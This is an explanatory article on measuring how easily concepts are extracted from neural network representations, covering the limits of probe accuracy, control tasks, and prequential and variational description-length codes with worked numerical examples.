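# Description length and usable information as measures of how easily a concept is extracted from a model's representations

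## Probes, and why their accuracy can mislead

Probing tests what a neural network's internal activity contains about its input. A researcher feeds the network examples that people have labelled for a concept, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true, and saves the numbers the network computes along the way. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, the researcher concludes that the numbers carry information about the concept.

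Researchers mostly report a probe's accuracy, which *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) describes as the usual proxy for how accessible information is. But accuracy can mislead, because probes can score highly on an untrained network and on randomly assigned labels. These two findings, from 2018 and 2019, led researchers to look for measures that also account for how many labelled examples or how complex a probe a high score requires.

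### Representations, layers and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens around it. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries. The vector a model computes for an input at a given layer is the input's *representation* at that layer. A sentence therefore has dozens of representations in a single model, and a concept may be much easier to read from some than from others.

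*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) follows this routine to detect four abstract concepts, including ambition. The researchers prompted a language model to write pairs of short texts with matching structure, one ambitious and one not, producing 11,854 labelled examples. They ran each example through Llama-3-8B and saved its representation at every layer. Their probe is linear: it multiplies each of the representation's 4,096 entries by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the text expresses ambition. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves Llama-3-8B unchanged.

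A probe with 4,096 weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so the researchers trained on 70% of the data, used 10% to make choices along the way, and kept the remaining 20% as a *held-out test set*. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe gets right. It was well above 50% at every layer except the bottom one, where the last token's vector does not yet contain information from the rest of the sentence.

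### Log loss, measured in bits

Accuracy registers only whether the probe's favourite label is the correct one. *Log loss* depends on how much probability the probe gave to the correct label. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs

log2(1/p) bits.

If a probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5, encoding that label takes 1 bit. It takes 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1, and the number of bits grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

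*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats the bits as the length of a message. Alice has a set of representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and both have a copy of the same probe. Information theory guarantees that Alice can encode all the labels for Bob in a message whose length, give or take a bit, is the sum of −log2 of the probability the probe gives each correct label. Without a probe, each label from a set of K equally likely ones takes log2 K bits, so a yes-or-no label takes 1 bit and one of 45 part-of-speech tags takes about 5.5.

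Suppose three probes have the same accuracy, each getting 90 of 100 balanced yes-or-no labels right. The first always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9, and its total log loss is 47 bits. The second always gives 0.99 and has a log loss of 68 bits, nearly all of it from the ten confident mistakes. The third always gives 0.6 and has a log loss of 80 bits. The mismatch between accuracy and log loss can be larger in practice. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, one probe picked the right answer out of four 66% of the time, yet its log loss was 1.307. A predictor that ignored the input and always gave the overall frequencies of the answers would have scored better, at 1.267. The paper attributes this to the probe choosing well but with little certainty.

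### High scores on a network that has learned nothing

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared networks trained on different tasks and used a *random encoder*, a network with the same architecture but untrained random weights, as a baseline. The networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. The probes, each with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to every word in a corpus of newspaper text. Zhang and Bowman repeated the experiment with a tenth and a hundredth of the labelled sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first layer of each network, next to that of a lookup table that gives every word its most frequent tag.

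| Labelled sentences used | Random encoder | Trained language model | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the labels, training the model on 63 million sentences appears to raise the probe's accuracy by three percentage points over the random encoder. With 1% of the labels, the gap is twenty points, and the random encoder does worse than the lookup table.

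An encoder with random weights still gives different words different vectors, and those vectors keep traces of the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with many training examples was memorising which configurations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its representation. The probes did better on the random encoder than on any trained network, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging cannot come from preserving word identities better.

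Newer architectures show the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 copies of it with random weights. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the real BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. For part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The outer layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words and remains readable after a pass through random layers.

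Probes on a model with random weights score poorly for some concepts. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe to separate true statements about animals from false ones. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, was between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Every probe on the trained model scored 1.0. Random weights probably work better for sentiment because a word such as "awful" reveals the sentiment of a review, whereas the words of a statement about an animal do not determine whether it is true. A random encoder is a demanding baseline only where the words themselves nearly determine the label.

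### High scores on labels that mean nothing

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and replaced the labels. Their *control task* for part-of-speech tagging assigns each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Pizza" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence of the corpus. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

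The representations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

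The large probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags, and its 92.8% on random tags shows how accurate it could have been through memorisation. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because probes can identify individual words more easily there.

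Control tasks are still used as a baseline for probe performance, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, and they continue to expose mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six language models for the colour of an object, with a top-10 score of at least 0.82 on each model. Control probes did as well or better, for instance 0.882 against 0.824 on the base version of Llama, so the apparent findings did not hold up. Other researchers have adapted the control to test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have relied on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average.

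Selectivity also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has a single fixed tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. The control score also depends on both the probe and the representation, because the probe must recover the word from the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a prompt reached 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Control tasks add little when memorising words cannot help the probe. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed for the number of times a character occurs in a word and tested only on words absent from training.

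### Smaller probes and fewer examples

Both findings suggested giving the probe less room to memorise, or fewer examples to memorise from. Zhang and Bowman's 1% condition uses fewer examples, and Hewitt and Liang's ten-unit probe has less room. Abdelwahab and colleagues made probes smaller still by compressing the representations until the probes had fewer than 80 parameters, and these still scored well. But these remedies do not always work. Cutting the training set made Hewitt and Liang's probes more selective on part of speech, but badly hurt their accuracy on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular way of restraining it, did not reliably help.

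Researchers also have to choose the size of the probe or the number of examples. Voita (2020) argues that nobody can know whether a setting tuned to give a low score on one control task is sensible for other tasks. Instead of tuning these settings, Voita and Titov proposed giving each probe a score in bits that counts the examples or weights it needs.

### The loss-data curve

The *loss-data curve* plots a probe's held-out log loss against the number of labelled examples it was trained on. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, the curve starts at about 1 bit, since an untrained probe can do no better than even odds. It falls as the number of examples grows and flattens out once more examples stop helping. The three rows of Zhang and Bowman's table are points on the equivalent curve for accuracy.

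Probes on two representations of the same sentences could reach the same accuracy and the same loss of 0.2 bits when trained on 10,000 examples. But one probe might reach that loss after 100 examples, while the other stays near 1 bit until it has seen 5,000. Someone with only a few hundred labels would find the first representation much more useful. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual validation score as a single vertical slice through the curve of loss against dataset size. It also shows that the curves for two representations can cross, so that the better representation at one dataset size is the worse one at another.

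### What a cheap concept might predict

*Concept salience* is how readily a model learns one concept rather than another that also fits its training labels. It matters in *weak-to-strong training*, where a researcher fine-tunes a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Those labels match the correct answers approximately but match the weak model's own judgement, including its errors, exactly. Which of the two the strong model learns determines whether it outperforms the weak model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that people who supervise systems more capable than themselves will be in the weak model's position.

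Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up in the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They suggested linear probe accuracy as one possible measure of salience, and listed a good definition of the term among the open problems. Besides the faults already described, probe accuracy has the drawback that a probe learns only the one concept the researcher has labelled, whereas salience is about what happens when two concepts compete.

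It is easy to confuse three questions: whether a concept is present in a representation, how easily a probe can extract it, and whether the model uses it. Presence is the least demanding. As Hewitt and Liang observe, if a representation preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so even the raw text would meet this standard. Ease of extraction depends on how many examples and how complex a probe the task requires, and here a trained network can improve on raw text. A model uses a concept only if the concept affects its output. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about a single object in a picture, and linear probes on the models' internal states could report the colours and number of the other objects almost perfectly, although the models didn't need that information to answer. To find out whether a model relied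 on some piece of information, a researcher has to alter it inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

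## Prequential codelength: the cost of learning the labels in sequence

Prequential codelength summarizes the whole loss-data curve as a single number of bits. If Alice and Bob both start with a copy of the trained probe, the length of Alice's message leaves out the information the probe learned from the labels, which Bob does not have yet. Alice could send him the weights first, but that can take a very long message. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) calculate that a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits to send at the usual 32 bits per weight. That is about 200 times as many bits as it takes to send every training label of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with no model at all.

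In the prequential code, Bob instead trains the probe himself, on labels that Alice has already sent. "Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Voita and Titov, who brought the method to probing, also call it the online code.

### Sending the labels block by block

Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and the points at which they will divide the data into blocks. They also share a random seed, because training involves random choices and they must end up with identical weights.

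1. Alice sends the labels of the first block at the uniform rate, log2 K bits each for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. Bob can do so because he has the representations and now also their labels.
3. Alice encodes the next block using the probabilities that the probe gives to its labels, and Bob decodes it with his identical probe.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the labels.

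If the blocks end at labels t1, t2 and so on up to n, the codelength is

L = t1 × log2 K + Σ log2(1 / p(y | x)).

The sum runs over every label y after the first block. Here x is the representation paired with y, and p is the probe trained on all the blocks before the one containing y.

Voita and Titov split the dataset into eleven blocks. The first holds 0.1 percent of the data, and each later block is about as large as all the earlier ones combined, so the share of labels sent roughly doubles with each block until it reaches 100 percent. The last probe trains on half of the labels and encodes the other half. The ten training sets add up to about the size of the full dataset, so computing the codelength takes roughly as much training as fitting a single probe to all the data, assuming the same number of passes over each set.

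Under this scheme, memorising labels adds to the codelength. For labels drawn independently and uniformly at random, Blier and Ollivier prove that any code has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits, however many labels there are. The random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task are easier to compress because a word keeps its tag wherever it occurs. Alice needs close to the full number of bits for a random tag when a word first appears, but few bits for its later appearances once the probe has memorised the word.

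### Why the total is an area

Alice encodes each label before the probe has trained on it, so the label's codelength is a held-out loss. On average, it equals the height of the loss-data curve at the number of examples the probe has seen. If Alice and Bob retrained the probe after every label, the average length of the whole message would be the sum of the curve's heights at 0, 1, …, n − 1 examples, which is the area under the curve. Each label serves first as a test example and then as a training example, so the calculation needs no separate test set.

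When labels are encoded in blocks, the probe is retrained only between blocks. A probe retrained partway through a block would usually predict the remaining labels better, so the codelength comes out somewhat too high. Researchers accept this because retraining a large network after every example is infeasible, as *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) points out. Retraining after every label becomes realistic with small probes and few features. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) defines its codelength one label at a time. The labels record whether a language model answered from a supplied text or from memory, and the probe's only inputs are the few highest importance scores that an explanation method gave to the words of that text.

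### Two representations with the same final loss

Alice has 1,000 labels to send, half yes and half no, and two representations of the same inputs. With either representation, she sends the first 100 labels at 1 bit each. After that, the probes trained on the two representations improve at different speeds.

| Labels | Bits per label on A | Total on A | Bits per label on B | Total on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
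| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | | 310 | | 430 |

The codelengths for A and B differ by 120 bits. The whole difference comes from labels 101 to 400, where the probe on A had already learned the concept and the probe on B was still learning it. A researcher who compared only the probes' held-out losses after training on 400 or more labels would conclude that the representations are equal.

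The *compression ratio* is the uniform codelength, here 1,000 bits, divided by the measured codelength. It is 3.2 for A and 2.3 for B, and a higher ratio means easier extraction. Blier and Ollivier invert the ratio. Their best codelength for the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, is 4.10 kilobits, against a uniform codelength of 199 kilobits. They report this as a ratio of 0.02, which Voita and Titov would report as 49. Extra labels would add 0.2 bits each on both A and B, so the two ratios would move closer together on a larger dataset.

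Bornschein and colleagues produced the same pattern with real networks. They superimposed three handwritten digits in each image, one red, one green and one blue, and always took the label from the red digit. They trained networks on the red channel alone, on red and green, and on all three. After 100,000 training examples, held-out performance did not clearly favor any of the three inputs. The codelength for the red channel alone was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter than for the other two. This gap built up during roughly the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the distractors.

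### Subtracting the final loss

Part of each total comes from uncertainty that remains after learning. If the final probe has a loss of 0.2 bits per label, encoding the 1,000 labels would take 200 bits even if its weights were already known. Subtracting these from each total leaves 110 bits for A and 230 for B, the extra bits due to learning. This remainder is the area under the loss-data curve and above the final loss.

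Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the labels. The prequential codelength is the length of the message when Bob does not know the weights, and the final model's log loss is its length when he does, so the difference estimates how much knowing the weights shortens the message. Voita and Titov use the same subtraction to split their codelengths into a part for the data and a part for the model.

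The final loss can be measured on the training labels or on new ones. Blier and Ollivier use the training labels. If a probe is flexible enough to fit those labels perfectly, its loss on them is near zero, so almost nothing is subtracted and the learning costs in the example would be close to the full 310 and 430 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the loss on new labels.

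A low learning cost can mean that the concept is easy to extract or that the probe learned nothing, so the learning cost is informative only alongside the final loss. If a third representation contained no trace of the concept, every label would take 1 bit to encode, the codelength would be 1,000 bits, and the learning cost would be zero.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply the subtraction to entire language models to measure how much structure, as opposed to noise, a model can learn from a dataset with a given amount of computation. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they consider the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data encoded with it. They define *epiplexity* as the length of that program. Nobody can search all such programs, so they train neural networks and estimate a trained network's length as the area under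 its loss curve and above its final loss.

One of their experiments shows the two ways epiplexity can be low. They trained language models to predict the outcome of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that updates by a fixed rule. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, and the loss fell almost at once. Rule 30 produces output that looks random to any observer with limited computation, and the loss never fell. Epiplexity was low in both cases. Rule 54 mixes regular and irregular behaviour, and there the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high.

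Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is a heuristic. It rests on an identity from algorithmic information theory, in which the length of the shortest program for the weights equals the length of the shortest program for the weights and data together, minus the length of the shortest program for the data given the weights. But a measured codelength is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound. The identity also doesn't limit how long the resulting program takes to run, which matters because the quantity being estimated is defined by a time limit. They therefore compare the estimate with *requential coding*, which transmits the weights explicitly. Alice trains a teacher model on the real data and sends Bob synthetic examples drawn from the teacher, and Bob trains a student on them. An example takes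 few bits to send when the student and teacher already make similar predictions. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two rank datasets similarly, and requential coding is 2 to 10 times slower. They recommend the prequential estimate for crude rankings, especially when a loss curve is already available. This suggests that the 110 and 230 bits in the example are more reliable for comparing A and B than for measuring how many bits the probes' weights contain.

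An estimate of model length can also help predict which of two features a learner will rely on. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat a neural network as choosing the predictor that minimizes the model length plus the bits needed to encode the labels with that model. They estimate the model length with prequential coding. Suppose a shortcut takes 110 bits to learn and then 0.4 bits to encode each label, while a better feature takes 230 bits to learn and then 0.2 bits per label. The totals are equal at 600 labels, so the shortcut gives the shorter description only when there are fewer labels than that. In their experiments with coloured digits, the features that trained networks relied on changed with the amount of data, in the order this calculation predicts.

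### When the learning cost bounds the length of the weights

The prequential message encodes only labels, not weights, yet Bob has the weights at the end. Blier and Ollivier interpret the prequential codelength minus the final model's log loss on its own training labels, but their interpretation leaves open exactly what length this difference measures. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference the *regret* and answers the question with a theorem.

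The theorem needs a definition of how long a set of weights is. Keep the inputs fixed, and imagine drawing a fresh set of labels from the true process and training on them, over and over. Some final weights θ would come up more often than others. Write T(θ | X) for the probability of ending at θ. A code designed for this distribution needs log2(1/T(θ | X)) bits to send θ, and this is the length the theorem uses. If training is deterministic, as it is with a fixed seed, and one further condition holds, then on average

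regret ≥ log2(1 / T(θ | X)).

The condition requires the trained model to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer would. This observer knows the inputs, the training procedure and the final weights, and infers which labels produced those weights.

The proof starts from the regret, which is the logarithm of the final model's probability for the labels divided by the prequential code's probability for them. Under the condition, replacing the model's probability with the backward probability can only make this expression smaller. Bayes' rule then splits the result into log2(1/T(θ | X)) and a second term, which measures how far the prequential predictions fall short of the true label probabilities. The second term is nonnegative on average, so dropping it gives the bound. When training is random, the weights also contain bits unrelated to the labels, and the bound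 covers only their information about the labels.

Yang and colleagues say the condition fails when a model underfits, because it gives its training labels too little probability. It also fails when a model memorises strongly, because its weights nearly identify the labels, which pushes the backward probability close to 1. They consider an intermediate case typical, in which many different sets of labels lead to the same weights and the model fits its training labels almost perfectly.

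Probes often do not meet this condition. The final probes in the example lose 0.2 bits on each of 1,000 labels, so they give the whole set of labels a probability of 2 to the power −200. To meet the condition, the weights would have to leave at least 200 bits of uncertainty about the labels. This seems unlikely for a linear probe trained with a fixed seed, since changing a few labels usually changes the weights. The theorem is probably of little use for such a probe, and where it does apply, it gives an upper bound that holds on average. If one representation has a learning cost of 110 bits and another 230, the true lengths of their probes could still be in the opposite order.

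The condition cannot be checked directly for a realistic network, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the regret tracks the gap between training and test performance. Across a grid of 540 networks on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the gap in loss was 0.92, higher than for any of the six measures they compared it with. Some of that correlation follows from the definitions, since the regret per label is the average loss on blocks the network had not yet seen minus the training loss, and the gap is the test loss minus the training loss. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, three of 99 networks had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a length. All three had a training accuracy below 25%.

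### Choosing the probe and how to train it

A codelength depends on the probe and its training procedure as well as on the representation. Voita and Titov computed it for ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. For part-of-speech tags on ELMo's first layer, the codelength stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. The probe mattered far more for the control task, which requires memorising random tags. There the codelength ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, growing as the layers became narrower. Researchers should therefore report the probe along with the codelength, and use the same probe when comparing representations.

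Training settings also affect the codelength, since a badly trained probe makes every later block take more bits to encode. Voita and Titov trained their standard probes with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. They halved the rate whenever an epoch, one pass through the training data, failed to improve the loss on a separate development set, and stopped after four such epochs in a row. Strictly, the codelength should include the development labels, because Bob would need them to know when to stop. Sending those 40,117 tags at the uniform rate would take about 220 kilobits, more than twice the codelength for the first layer. Omitting them lowers every layer's codelength by the same amount, so the ranking of layers does not change, but the absolute codelengths and compression ratios look better than a real transmission could achieve.

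Bob can follow certain stopping rules. Bornschein and colleagues set aside 10% of the labels already sent and used them to adjust the model's confidence. Blier and Ollivier let Alice pick the best number of epochs for each block, up to ten, and include her choice in the message, which adds very little to its length.

The order of examples matters because the probe encodes later labels using what it learned from earlier ones. If Alice sent all the positive labels first, the probe would learn to always predict positive, and the first negative labels would take a great many bits to encode. Bornschein and colleagues shuffled each dataset into one fixed sequence. A single shuffle can still put unusually helpful or misleading examples into the smallest blocks, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several shuffles when two codelengths are close.

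The size of the first block sets a minimum codelength. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech data has 950,028 training words and 45 tags, so the first 0.1% takes about 5 kilobits, one twentieth of the total codelength on the first layer. A first block of 1% would have taken about 52 kilobits, over half of the reported total. On small datasets, 0.1% can be too small a first block. One of Voita and Titov's tasks has 6,851 training examples and 19 possible labels, so 0.1% is seven examples, too few to include every label. In the worked example, with its 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the first probe would train on a single label.

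Researchers must also decide whether to train each new probe from scratch or continue from the previous one. Continuing saves computation, and Yang and colleagues did it across up to 40 blocks. But Bornschein and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained first on part of the data and then on all of it generalise worse than networks trained on all of it from the start. For large image models, they got the shortest codelengths in most cases by updating one network continuously on small batches while replaying earlier examples. A linear probe trains in seconds, so there is little reason not to train it from scratch each time.

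### Overfitting on the early blocks

A probe with thousands of weights can usually fit a hundred labels perfectly, whether or not the representation contains the concept. It then tends to be very confident about new examples, and log loss is high for confident mistakes. Suppose that on representation A the probe trained on the first 100 labels gets 70 of the next 100 right and always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99. The 30 mistakes take 6.6 bits each to encode, and the block takes 200 bits instead of 40. A's total rises from 310 to 470 bits, which is more than B's.

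The total can exceed the uniform codelength. If the probe's loss were still 2 bits per label on the next 200 labels and 0.6 on the last 600, the message would take 1,060 bits, 60 more than sending the labels without a probe, even though the probe would be predicting better than chance by the end.

Blier and Ollivier saw this problem when they trained a network with 13 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. Its codelength per label fell below the uniform rate after about 1,000 examples, but its total codelength stayed above the uniform total until 5,000 because the network had to make up for its high early losses. Statisticians call this the *catch-up phenomenon*. The remedy is to let Alice switch models between blocks, for example using the uniform code until a network does better, and to include her choices in the message. Switching shortened the CIFAR-10 codelength from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits,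 and choosing among stopping times for the same network alone shortened it to 34.9.

Another remedy is to calibrate the probe. Bornschein and colleagues multiply the network's output scores by a single positive number before converting them to probabilities, and tune that number on labels set aside from earlier blocks. When the network does no better than chance on those labels, the number shrinks towards zero and the predictions approach even odds, so each new label takes about as many bits as under a uniform code. This adds one parameter and keeps most of the benefit of switching. Without calibration or a similar precaution, a long codelength may reflect the probe's overconfidence on a few dozen examples more than a poorly encoded concept. This risk grows with the number of entries in the representation.

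### Unbalanced labels

The uniform code treats all K labels as equally likely. When they are not, a probe can achieve a shorter codelength without using the representation. Suppose 95% of 1,000 labels are "no". A predictor that always gives "no" a probability of 0.95 encodes the labels in about 286 bits, or 0.29 bits per label, for a compression ratio of 3.5. Representation A had a lower ratio, 3.2, although it did contain the concept. Its labels were evenly split.

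Voita and Titov mention a code that uses only the label frequencies as another trivial baseline, but they compute their compression ratios against the uniform code. These ratios work for comparing layers on one task, since every layer has the same uniform codelength, but they can mislead when comparing tasks. If the ratio is 50 for one concept and 10 for another, the gap may partly reflect differences in label balance.

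Dividing the length of the frequency code by the measured codelength removes this advantage. For the unbalanced labels above, the predictor that ignored the representation would then score about 1. On average, the saving over the frequency code cannot exceed the mutual information between representations and labels, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. Sun and colleagues report bits per label, which depend on how balanced the labels are. They also report an estimate of the mutual information divided by the entropy of the labels, where 0.20 means that the scores remove a fifth of the uncertainty about the labels. They report both because their mutual information estimate has no penalty for complexity and is prone to overfitting, whereas the codelength includes the extra bits needed while the predictor is still learning.

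## Variational codelength and model evidence: charging for the probe's weights

In the prequential code Alice never sends the probe's weights, because Bob rebuilds them from labels he already has. She could instead send the weights first and the labels afterwards. The length of the first part would then show how complicated a probe the concept needs, provided Alice can keep that part short.

### Two-part codes

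A *two-part code* describes the weights θ and then gives the labels, encoded with the probabilities that the probe with those weights assigns to them:

L = L(θ) + Σ log2(1 / pθ(y | x)).

The second term is the probe's log loss on its own training labels. The first can be far larger if each weight takes 32 bits. The default probe in Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiments has about 2.07 million weights, which would take 66 million bits to send, whereas sending all the labels without a probe would take 5.2 million.

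Methods for compressing trained networks don't shrink them enough to give a shorter codelength than the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier cite a compressed MNIST network that still takes more than 400 kilobits, twice the uniform codelength of the labels.

Much of the waste comes from sending every weight at the same precision. Suppose Alice and Bob agree in advance on a *prior* α, a probability distribution over the values a weight might take. If Alice rounds a weight w to a grid with spacing t, sending it takes about log2(1/(t × α(w))) bits. Halving the spacing adds one bit to every weight, whether or not the extra precision affects the predictions. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) calls this "a terrible waste of bits", because a network may predict almost as well with some very imprecise weights.

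### Getting bits back

Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a distribution instead of a single value, and training adjusts its mean and standard deviation. β denotes the resulting distribution over all the weights. With a technique called *bits-back coding*, sending a distribution takes fewer bits than sending a single value. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to a 1990 scheme by Chris Wallace.

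1. Alice draws one precise value for each weight from β, using a string of random bits to make the choice.
2. She sends these values, encoded with the prior α, and then the labels, encoded with the probe that has these weights.
3. Bob decodes the weights and the labels. He now has everything Alice trained on, so he runs the same training procedure and obtains β.
4. From β and the values Alice drew, Bob works out which random bits she used.

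Alice could have used the random bits to send another message, so we subtract their length from the total codelength. The table shows the arithmetic for one weight, assuming a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a grid spacing of 0.001.

| Weight's distribution | Bits Alice sends | Bits Bob gets back | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.01 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
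| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (same as the prior) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |

A grid ten times finer would add 3.3 bits to both middle columns and leave the net number of bits unchanged. Only the spread of the weight's distribution matters, and a weight that training has determined only roughly takes few bits to send.

### The variational codelength

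On average, Alice sends log2(1/α(θ)) bits for the weights and Bob gets back log2(1/β(θ)), with the grid spacing cancelling. The difference, averaged over draws from β, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of β from α, written KL(β ‖ α). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as β moves away from the prior or becomes narrower. Adding the cost of the labels gives the *variational codelength*:

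L = KL(β ‖ α) + E[Σ log2(1 / pθ(y | x))],

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β.

The researcher trains the probe to minimise this sum. More noise in a weight lowers the first term, but raises the second if the predictions depend on that weight. Training therefore moves a weight that doesn't help towards the prior, where it adds nothing to the codelength. A weight that helps predict many labels becomes precise and adds several bits.

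Blier and Ollivier tested whether counting the weights in the codelength stops a network from memorising labels. They took a network that can fit random MNIST labels perfectly under ordinary training and trained it to minimise the variational codelength instead. With the true labels, the codelength fell below the uniform codelength, and the weights accounted for about half of the total. With random labels, the codelength settled at the uniform one and the weights contained no information.

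### Probes that shrink while they train

Voita and Titov built their variational probes from the *Bayesian compression* layers introduced in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017). In these layers, all the weights leaving a unit share one random scale, and the prior favours scales near zero. If the noise in a scale outweighs its mean, the unit passes on no reliable signal, and the researcher can delete the unit and all its weights. Deleting scattered individual weights would save less, because Alice would also have to tell Bob where the surviving ones were.

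One of the two priors that Louizos and colleagues offer is log-uniform. Its total probability is infinite, so no real code corresponds to it, and the divergence contains an arbitrary constant, which carries over to the absolute codelength. The constant cancels in comparisons between layers that use the same starting probe, but it affects comparisons with the prequential code.

Voita and Titov trained these probes for 200 epochs, because pruning is slow, and then counted the surviving units. For each probe, the table lists the number of ELMo vector entries it still uses, followed by the number of units left in each of its two hidden layers. Every probe started at 1024-1000-1000.

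| ELMo layer | Part of speech | Accuracy | Control task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406-33-49 | 93.5 | 427-214-137 | 96.3 |
| 1 | 664-55-35 | 97.7 | 824-272-260 | 92.2 |
| 2 | 750-75-41 | 97.3 | 815-308-481 | 88.7 |

Layer 0 holds one fixed vector per word, with no information from the rest of the sentence. The control probe was more accurate on this layer, but it kept about 127,000 weights, while the part-of-speech probe kept about 17,000. Accuracy alone would suggest that random tags are easier to extract than real ones, because it doesn't account for the number of weights. Training determined the smaller size, so nobody had to choose it.

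The variational code also depends less on the probe's starting width. For random tags on layer 1, its codelength was 470 kilobits whether the two hidden layers started with 1,000, 500 or 250 units each, while the prequential codelength increased with each reduction in width. The variational codelength increased only at 100 units and below, where the probe had fewer units than the 272 and 260 it kept when the starting width did not limit it.

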